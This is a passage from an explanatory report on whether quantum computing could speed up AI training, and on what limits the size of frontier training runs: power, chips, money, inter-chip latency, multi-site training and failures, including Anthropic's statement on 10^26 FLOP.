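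For GPT-3, the list would include 3 × 10^22 products of two parameters, far too many to store in conventional memory, but 75 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them. For *n* parameters and *T* training steps, Liu and colleagues proved a running time proportional to *T*² times a power of log *n*, or to *T* in the best case.

The proof assumes a fully error-corrected quantum computer. It does not require QRAM, but it assumes that most parameters are zero, so that the rest can be loaded and read out quickly. Training must also be dissipative, meaning that small disturbances die out over time. Otherwise, the error from cutting the list short grows out of control.

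Liu and colleagues tested these assumptions on conventional computers. They took an image-recognition network with 7 million parameters, kept the largest 10% of them and tracked an estimate of the error during further training. The estimate fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore suggest reading out the parameters every 100 steps and reloading them. In their test, this reset the error but reduced the network's accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they checked only whether training was dissipative.

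Keeping 10% of a large model's parameters would still leave far too many to read out. A tenth of GPT-3's parameters would fill 2.8 × 10^11 bits, and a 38-qubit state gives at most 38 bits per run. Reading them out would therefore take at least 7 billion runs, or more than 200 years at one second each. The running time depends only on log *n* if the number of non-zero parameters hardly grows with the size of the model, which is not the case for large language models. Kammerlander and colleagues also warn that practical problems often do not meet the assumptions of Carleman linearisation.

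### Speedups that classical algorithms removed

In 2016, Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It uses a table of *m* users and *n* products in which a small number *k* of patterns explains most preferences. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) gives its running time as a power of *k* times log(*mn*), which made it exponentially faster in the size of the table than the best classical algorithm known then.

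Ewin Tang later found a classical algorithm whose running time also hardly depends on the size of the table. The quantum algorithm needs the data in a tree that stores sums of squares, and Tang realised that a classical computer could use the same tree for random sampling. For the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 4, whose squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16, the tree stores 5 for the left pair, 20 for the right pair and 25 for the total. A classical program goes right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20, so it picks the last number with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to 1, 2, 2 and 4 gives the last position with the same probability. Tang's algorithm finds the main patterns from a limited number of such samples.

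Researchers call this dequantisation. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) extended it to several other methods, including support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) quotes Tang's rule that, for a fair comparison, a classical algorithm should get equivalent access to random samples if the quantum algorithm gets its data as ready-made states.

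A smaller quantum speedup may remain. The running time of Tang's original algorithm grew with the 24th power of the ratio between the overall size of the table's entries and the strength of the weakest pattern kept, while the quantum time grows in proportion to that ratio. At a ratio of 10, the factors are 10^24 for Tang's algorithm and 10 for the quantum one. Later work narrowed such gaps. *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) gives a classical regression algorithm whose running time grows with the 11th power of the condition number, compared with the first power for quantum algorithms. Tang's approach also works only when a few patterns dominate the data, so it does not replace HHL for sparse matrices without such patterns.

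### The crossover time for quadratic speedups

Grover's search algorithm takes a circuit that rates any candidate and finds one with a good rating among *N* possibilities in about √*N* evaluations. It needs little data if the circuit is simple, and it can be adapted to many problems.

Grover's algorithm is a poor substitute for ordinary training. Even a tiny model with 100 parameters of 16 bits has 2^1600 possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2^800 evaluations to search them. Developers instead use gradient descent, which calculates how the error changes with each parameter and adjusts them all to reduce it. *No quantum speedup over gradient descent for non-smooth convex optimization* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that quantum computers cannot generally beat gradient descent when given only a function's value and slope at the points they query. The proof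 concerns the hardest non-smooth convex functions, so an algorithm that exploited the structure of neural networks could still do better.

For problems with a quadratic speedup, speed is the main obstacle. Suppose that the quantum computer needs *M* steps of length *t_q* and the classical computer needs *M*² steps of length *t_c*. The quantum computer finishes first if

*M* × *t_q* < *M*² × *t_c*, which means *M* > *t_q* / *t_c*

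Its own running time is *M* × *t_q*, so it wins only on runs longer than

**crossover time = t_q² / t_c**

If, for example, *t_q* = 10^-2 seconds and *t_c* = 10^-11 seconds, the crossover comes at 10^9 quantum steps, after 10^7 seconds or about 116 days. The classical computer needs 10^18 steps for the same problem, which also take 10^7 seconds.

The table compares these illustrative values with published ones. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) bases its values on superconducting qubits. Simulated annealing is a common method for finding good solutions to problems with many possible combinations.

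| Case | t_q (seconds) | t_c (seconds) | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 10^-2 | 10^-11 | 116 days |
| One 16-bit multiplication, specialised chip (Hoefler and colleagues) | 9.5 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-15 | 58 days |
| Very simple function, one processor core (Babbush and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^-2 | 3.3 × 10^-8 | 2.4 hours |
| The same function, classical work 1,000 times as fast | 1.7 × 10^-2 | 3.3 × 10^-11 | 100 days |
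| Simulated annealing, one processor core (Babbush and colleagues) | 0.44 | 7 × 10^-9 | 320 days |

Hoefler and colleagues assume a quantum step about 100 times as fast as in the illustration, but their classical step is about 5,500 times as fast, because one chip does many multiplications at once. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving the crossover time half as long. The 2.4-hour result is less promising if the classical computer has more cores, because most problems with quadratic speedups are easy to divide among processors. Babbush and colleagues point out that error correction alone would probably occupy thousands of classical cores.

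The 58-day crossover time is for a function with a single multiplication, and it grows in proportion to the number of multiplications. GPT-3 performs 175 billion multiplications to process one token. If a search had to run that computation for each candidate, the crossover would come after 28 billion years, even against a single specialised chip.

With a stronger speedup, the quantum computer overtakes the classical one much sooner. If the classical computer needs *M*³ steps, the illustrative values give a crossover after about five minutes, and if it needs *M*⁴, after ten seconds. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how many 16-bit multiplications each evaluation could contain if the crossover had to come within 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The limit was 0.2 for a quadratic speedup, 45,800 for a cubic one and 2.8 million for a quartic one. A large language model needs far more multiplications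 than even the quartic limit for a single token.

Much faster error correction would change these results. Babbush and colleagues found that operations 1,000 times as fast would reduce the crossover time for simulated annealing from 880 years to 7.7 hours, with 1,000-fold classical parallelism in both cases. They thought operations this fast would probably require a major breakthrough. Kammerlander and colleagues still left quadratic speedups out of their 2026 compendium, because these are unlikely to make up for the overhead of early error-corrected machines. The compendium does not include neural network training.

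### Trainable quantum circuits

A third approach uses the quantum circuit as the model. The input data determine the initial state, gates with adjustable angles transform it, and the average of many measurements is the prediction. A conventional computer then changes the angles to reduce the error. The circuits can be short, so researchers have tried them on processors without error correction.

Training these circuits takes many runs because the machine has to measure the effect of each angle separately. The usual method is to run the circuit with one angle increased by a quarter turn, then with that angle decreased by the same amount. The difference between the results gives the slope for that angle. A circuit with a million angles therefore needs two million variants, each run many times. In a conventional network, a single backward pass gives the slopes for all parameters.

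Larger circuits often have a worse problem, called the barren plateau. Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024) call it a key obstacle in *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing*. In a deep circuit with random angles, the measured average is almost the same whatever the angles are, so the slope gives no useful direction. The typical slope in such circuits shrinks roughly as 1/√(2^*n*) for *n* qubits.

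The random error in an average of *R* measurements is about 1/√*R*, so detecting the slope takes around 2^*n* runs. At a million runs per second, detecting the slope for a single angle takes about one second with 20 qubits (a million runs) and 36 years with 50 qubits (about 10^15 runs). The problem comes from the circuit's design and occurs even without hardware errors, so better hardware would not solve it.

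Some designs avoid barren plateaus, for example by restricting the circuit to a small part of the possible states. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, examined many common designs and found that the same restriction often lets a conventional computer simulate the training, though it may first need some measurements from a quantum device. Their evidence comes from individual cases rather than a general proof, so useful exceptions may exist.

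#### A quantum addition to Llama

In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) added quantum circuits to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They inserted 1,024 small blocks into one layer, each of which rotates four numbers and can run on two qubits. They trained only the blocks' 6,144 parameters and left the original model unchanged. The model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, fell by 1.4%, from 8.877 to 8.752.

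Aizpurua and colleagues trained the blocks on conventional computers and used IBM's 156-qubit processor only to run the finished model. Rotating the numbers for one token takes 16,384 ordinary multiplications. The quantum processor took just over three minutes for the first token, equivalent to about 88 multiplications per second, and almost four and a half hours for a sequence of 83 tokens.

An unrestricted classical matrix in the same place lowered perplexity by 3.3%, although it had 2,730 times as many parameters. The compact design is therefore a benefit, but classical computers can use it too. Aizpurua and colleagues expect an advantage from larger blocks, because a 10-qubit circuit with about 2,000 parameters can represent a transformation that would otherwise need about 524,000. Noise currently prevents that advantage. In tests on a smaller model with simulated hardware errors, increasing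 the block size from two to three qubits raised perplexity 35-fold.

### A memory advantage on ordinary data

The strongest theoretical result of 2026 concerns memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use ordinary data in quantum algorithms without QRAM. The quantum computer receives one random example at a time, applies a small rotation that depends on it, and discards the example.

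Suppose there are *N* possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and the computer sees *M* random examples. Whenever an input with the label 1 appears, the computer rotates the part of the quantum state for that input by an angle of π*N*/*M*. Each input appears about *M*/*N* times, so the rotations for an input with the label 1 add up to about

(*M*/*N*) × (π*N*/*M*) = π

An angle of π reverses the sign of that part of the state, and parts labeled 0 do not change. Algorithms such as HHL can use these signs to look up the labels of all inputs in superposition.

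Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log *N* can solve certain linear equations, sort data into two classes or find the main direction of variation in data. A classical machine using the same number of examples would need memory that grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions about classical computers, but it uses specially constructed hard cases, so it does not rule out a classical method that needs little memory for a particular real dataset.

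They also estimated the saving for film reviews and for measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the accuracy of classical methods that store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. They calculated these estimates on conventional computers because no quantum processor could run the algorithm. The classical methods need little memory, since they store at most 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each.

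The method saves little or no time. Each time the algorithm uses the data, it needs a fresh stream of examples, and the total number of examples grows with the square of the number of uses. With a billion possible inputs and 100 uses, the computer needs around 10^13 examples, ignoring further factors that depend on the accuracy required. At 10 microseconds each, loading them would take more than three years, though parallel processing might shorten this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers with enough memory may be faster in practice.

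Large language models are limited much more by arithmetic than by the memory needed to store their data. The 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text would fit in 600 gigabytes, less than the combined memory of eight A100s. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers post by the study's lead author, says the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for such models. The post suggests large physics experiments as a better use, because they produce more data than they can store.

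### Quantum data and simulation

Quantum processors have a clearer advantage when the data are already in quantum form. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, studied a simple network whose output rises and falls like a wave as its input changes. The task is to find the wave's direction and frequency. Gradient descent needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because the error is nearly the same for almost all wrong answers. A quantum computer can find the frequency efficiently with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves.

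The algorithm needs each example to be a superposition of all inputs with their correct outputs. Measuring such a state gives just one ordinary example, so a collection of ordinary examples is no substitute. The algorithm also needs a large, accurate quantum computer. The result proves that gradient descent can fail where a quantum method succeeds, but a developer with a collection of text could not use that method.

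A classical model may be enough even when the data come from a quantum process. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) showed that classical models, given examples, can learn to predict some quantities that are hard to calculate directly. It also proposed a test that compares how a classical and a quantum model measure the similarity of data points. If the measurements are close, the quantum model cannot predict much better than the classical one. The study found a clear quantum advantage in simulations with up to 30 qubits, on datasets constructed to show one.

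Experiments have confirmed a quantum advantage in measuring physical systems. In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (2025), researchers used entangled light to learn how a process randomly shifts light waves. They needed 10^11 times fewer samples than conventional methods without entanglement, although their entangled states were imperfect and they used no error correction. *Quantum advantage in learning single mode bosonic channels* (2026) reports an advantage on a related task without entanglement, using squeezed light, in which one property fluctuates less than usual and another fluctuates more. Both experiments used a quantum device to gather information about a physical process, so the advantage they show is closer to better sensing than to faster training.

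Simulation of molecules and materials is the other promising use. It starts from a short description of a physical system, so loading the data takes little time, and the speedup over exact classical methods can be exponential. Hoefler and colleagues consider it the most promising application of quantum computers. IBM reported in July 2026 that the companies Qedma and BlueQubit and the Japanese institute RIKEN had used methods that reduce the effect of errors, without full error correction, to observe quantum phenomena that leading classical simulations could not reproduce.

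Accurate simulations could also supply training data for AI models that predict the forces between atoms, with conventional chips doing the training. Multiverse Computing has already tried something similar with a language model. In September 2026 it announced, in *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, that a hybrid model running partly on IBM's 156-qubit processor had generated some of the data for retraining its coding model. A conventional language model can also generate such training examples.

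## What limits the size of a single training run

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run could reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The study assumed that a run would last between two and nine months and calculated the largest run that each constraint would allow.

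| Constraint in 2030 | Expected supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

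Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest constraint on the size of a training run, followed by chips. Data seemed less urgent, because the web contains around 500 trillion tokens of text, 14 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. Images and video could add almost as much again. The estimate left out AI-generated text, which could extend the supply further.

### Electric power at one site

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including servers, network and cooling. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about 670,000 H100s. With 40% utilisation, they would deliver in 100 days

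670,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP

This is more than four times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Newer chips allow larger runs. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 uses about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, or 930 watts with an extra 10% for cooling. At that efficiency, one gigawatt would deliver 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and training at 8 bits instead of 16 could double that.

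Epoch AI calculated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using about 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the 9 gigawatts Pilz and colleagues projected.

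Sites have grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. It expected the largest campuses to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts of power in 2030, but by November 2026 Colossus 2 already had 1.25 gigawatts for its computing equipment alone. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 5 gigawatts in mid-2028.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. Running a one-gigawatt site for 100 days takes 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, or about $210 million of electricity at Epoch AI's figure of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for data centres. The chips would cost $20 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $30,000 each. Epoch AI calculated that even a developer that had to pay for its own gas power plants would spend only about 20% more per chip. This could reach 40% by 2030, because chips are becoming cheaper faster than they are becoming more efficient.

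The harder problem is getting the power in time. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years, power plants have waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and large transformers can take two years to obtain. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, which is a good reason to generate power on site, but gas plants may need new pipelines. A company can avoid part of the problem by dividing a run among several sites.

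### Chip and memory production

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins them. In 2024, packaging and memory were scarcer than processors. Epoch AI estimated that the two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre production lines. TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity within the year from about 15,000 wafers a month to as many as 35,000. Memory makers had sold almost all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026 and were converting ordinary memory production lines to make more.

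The study projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Later data fit this range. The computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, so if each chip became about 1.5 times as fast every year, the number of chips grew by about 70% a year. Production of packaging and memory probably grew faster than the number of chips, because a B200 contains two large dies and more memory than an H100. Output can also jump when a new chip model arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

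A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require almost 20 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as Colossus 2 has. If one developer could get a fifth of all chips, the world would need 100 million H100-equivalents for that developer to have enough. Total sales should reach about 50 million by the end of 2026 and, at recent growth rates, would pass 100 million in late 2027, so worldwide supply looks sufficient well before 2030.

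However, a single developer's share may be smaller than the 10% to 40% that Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at most a quarter of the operating capacity at the end of 2025, an average of no more than about 8% each. Google is more likely to reach the assumed range, because it designs its own chips and owns a large stock of them.

Manufacturers could raise this limit by using more of their most advanced production lines for AI chips, which would leave fewer for phone and laptop chips. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nanometres and below for AI chips, and packaging and memory production kept pace, there would be enough chips for training runs of 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

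### Money

Spending on computing power has grown about as fast as training compute. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These costs took up 58% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

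A developer can rent the chips for one run instead of paying for a whole site. At an assumed rent of $2 per H100-hour, the 100-day run on one gigawatt would cost about $3.2 billion, a third of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Someone still has to pay for the site before the run begins, and will do so only if the chips can earn money for years afterwards. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has signed chip contracts worth about $800 billion.

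The growth rate can't last long, though. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach $640 billion in late 2028. Its revenue would have to grow about as quickly, or investors would have to cover a rapidly widening gap. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, around the time natural text runs out.

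### Delays between chips

With more chips, each one has less arithmetic to do in a training step. But the chips also have to wait for one another, and that waiting time doesn't shrink. Training has to happen in sequence, because the developer's software must finish one update of the parameters before the next batch of data can use the new values. A run therefore takes at least

**number of updates × minimum time per update**

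#### The minimum time per update

Each layer of a language model needs the results of the one before. Epoch AI calculates the shortest possible delay for a server with eight A100s:

1. Starting and completing even a very small matrix multiplication takes a chip about 4.5 microseconds.
2. Combining the results from the eight chips takes another 9.2 microseconds, which makes 13.7 in total.
3. Each layer requires four such multiplications in a row.
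4. The data pass through every layer twice, forwards and backwards, so each layer adds 8 × 13.7 = 110 microseconds to the update.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each update would take at least 10.5 milliseconds, even on an unlimited number of chips. At that rate, its roughly 94,000 updates would take about 16.5 minutes. Real training runs take weeks because of the amount of arithmetic, so this minimum time hardly mattered in 2020.

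#### Why batches cannot grow without end

Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. Each token gives a slightly different indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over a batch reduces the random differences. Once the average is accurate, more tokens barely change it, and the software could have used them for a further update instead. The critical batch size marks the point where this starts to happen. A common approximation, from research at OpenAI, is

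updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical size / batch size)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical size)

| Batch size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Tokens, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that reduces the number of updates by less than half but takes 5.5 times as much data and computation. The satellite-image model on LineShine had the same problem.

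#### How the delays add up

Larger models need more tokens and usually have more layers. Epoch AI assumes that tokens grow in proportion to parameters and layers grow with the cube root of parameters. Ten times the training compute then means about 3.2 times as many parameters, 3.2 times as many tokens and 1.5 times as many layers. With a fixed batch size, the minimum duration rises by the product of the increases in tokens and layers, a factor of about 4.6.

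If a model is large enough, delays alone take up all the time available for training. Epoch AI's example is a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained in batches of 60 million tokens, the batch size OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or 233 million updates. To finish in nine months, each update can take only a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. The run would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and a larger one couldn't finish in nine months.

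A cluster large enough for such a run would have to split each multiplication over many servers, which would raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer. With batches of the same size, the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. If the critical batch size grows with the model, as some researchers expect, the limit rises about tenfold. All these limits are thousands of times larger than Grok 4's training compute.

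Efficiency will suffer earlier. When a developer splits a model over more chips, each chip multiplies smaller matrices and reuses each number less often, so moving data takes up more of the time. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, data movement begins to take longer than arithmetic at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on 2024 hardware. That is 40 times Grok 4's training compute, and about what a campus of several gigawatts would allow. Servers that connect more chips directly would help, and Nvidia now sells systems that connect 72 instead of eight. Developers could also use models with fewer layers or write faster communication software, as Meta did for Llama 3.1.

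### Training across several sites

A training run split among several sites can use more power, and the sites don't need to communicate constantly. Each site can hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch. The sites then only have to combine their proposed parameter changes once per update, while the layer-by-layer exchanges stay within each site.

The distance between data centres limits how often they can update a model they are training together. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting the main American data centres. Combining each centre's changes to the model takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so there is time for at most about 240 million updates in 300 days. Epoch AI calculated that this would be enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

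The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. At 8 bits per parameter, the changes for a model with 16 trillion parameters amount to 128 terabits. The usual method sends them around the loop twice, so a link built around one network switch with 51.2 terabits per second would take

2 × 128 / 51.2 = 5 seconds

per update. Training that model on 320 trillion tokens requires 5.3 million updates, or just over 300 days for communication alone, and the run would reach only 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can add switches and fibres, and Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The cost would be modest compared with that of the chips.

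Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Training over long distances is therefore mainly an engineering problem, and a developer can combine several one-gigawatt sites instead of waiting for a much larger one. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because each site can generate answers without exchanging data with the others at every layer.

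### Hardware failures

In the simplest kind of training, all chips wait for one another, so a single failure can stop the whole run. The software then has to replace the faulty part, load the latest saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since that copy was saved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Most were due to hardware. Meta still kept the chips training over 90% of the time.

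More chips mean more frequent failures. At Meta's rate of interruptions per chip, a site with 670,000 H100s would have one every 4.5 minutes. If each interruption stopped training for two minutes, Meta's cluster would lose about 1% of its time and the larger site about 31%.

The loss is much smaller if a failure stops only part of the site. Suppose the developer divides the chips into groups of 10,000, each with a full copy of the model. A group would fail about every five hours and lose less than 1% of its time, while the others continued with a slightly smaller batch. Spare servers and copies of the model in neighbouring servers' memory also shorten the stops. Smaller teams may not have software this good. Apertus's developers expected interruptions to lengthen their run by about half.

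Hardware failures reduce utilisation and make very large runs harder to manage, but they don't set a fixed maximum size. Epoch AI did not include such failures among the constraints it examined.

### The longest run worth doing

A run that lasts twice as long delivers twice as many FLOP, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. Suppose that a model must be ready on a certain date, that the developer fixes the chips and methods when training starts, and that a fixed budget buys *g* times as much effective training each year. A run of *L* years then achieves an amount proportional to *L* / *g*^*L*, which is greatest when

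**duration in years = 1 / ln *g***

If the only improvement were that a dollar bought 49% more computation each year, the best duration would be two and a half years. But algorithms also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. Including this gain gives *g* = 1.49 × 6 = 8.9 and shortens the best duration to five and a half months.

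By the same formula, a 100-day run achieves about 90% of the maximum with 40% less chip time. This may explain why reported runs are much shorter than the theoretical best. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days, and GPT-4's training is estimated to have taken around 100 days. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had grown about 20% longer each year since 2010, but it thought developers were unlikely to train for more than a year.

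The limit is flexible because developers can change the data and some methods during a run, or resume training an existing model. If they resume training, it's unclear where one run ends and the next begins. In a LessWrong comment, Vladimir Nesov infers from published results that OpenAI and Anthropic probably resume training existing models.

### Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the computation behind its models and that many used far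 less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The one-gigawatt site in the example above could deliver 10^26 FLOP in 4.4 days. About 29,000 H100s, using 44 megawatts, could do the same in 100 days. Companies had clusters of that size in 2024, so power, chip production and communication delays can't have prevented Anthropic from training these models on a much larger scale.

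The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). That rules out the simplest explanation for the low number, that Anthropic counted only the first stage.

But the statement leaves out a good deal:

- **The largest models.** "Most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic didn't name them. Nesov considers it likely that the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's most capable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. His guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26, based partly on prices.
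- **Unreleased models.** Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above any released Claude model.
- **Work outside the run.** Training depends on experiments, abandoned attempts and data generated by other models. The published statements don't make clear whether the total includes any of this.
- **Precision.** The statement doesn't distinguish 8-bit operations from slower 16-bit ones.
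- **Other developers.** Grok 4 used about five times as much.

Even if Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is right, the run used only an eighth of the computation that one gigawatt of H100s can deliver in 100 days. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will use more, at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would delay that stage by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so the immediate limit on the run is the company's own decision.

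### Where the rest of the hardware goes

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Downing reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

Final training runs probably made up a small part of Anthropic's research spending. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Five such runs would cost $700 million, or 8% of the half-year's bill. Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and does not publish what it pays for them, but even at twice the price, most of its research spending would be left for other work.

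Much of that work consists of experiments. To test a new method, researchers train one model with it and one without, usually at a small scale first. Many methods fail, and some work only on small models, so the promising ones need further tests at larger scales. Developers also use chips to generate training data and to evaluate models.

Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, this stage used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's initial training. The computation used for reinforcement learning then grew roughly tenfold every three to five months. That pace could last only while the stage was small, because once reinforcement learning makes up most of a developer's training computation, it can't grow much faster than the supply of chips.

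Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing during one week in July 2026, and research led by AI systems about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These shares don't show how much computing went to final training runs.

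Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that, across the industry, training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power. This corrects the 2024 study, which assumed that the largest company would have 33% of America's 30 gigawatts of AI power and could use 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one run. If the company could use only a third of its share, the run would get 3.3 gigawatts. That isn't a firm limit, because companies can pause other work for an important run.

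### Does hardware still set the pace?

Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

There is a strong case that algorithms have loosened the link between training compute and capability for single runs. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP two years later with less than 3 × 10^24. More training compute also no longer guarantees a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of many capability tests, compared with 149 for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong essay, guesses that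 algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress.

Finding better algorithms takes hardware too, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone, for example by using AI systems as researchers, makes progress 2.1 times as fast. If computing also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast, because researchers can test all the additional ideas. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI systems. Tadepalli puts the AI systems' share below half, after allowing for the growth in computing that would accompany the extra labour.

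Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In their model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in computing, so a hardware slowdown would also slow growth in capabilities. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, so their result follows from that assumption more than it tests it.

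The best direct evidence on the computation needed to develop new methods suggests a weaker link between computing power and innovation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. But the catalogue covers methods that succeeded, so it omits the computation companies use on methods that fail.

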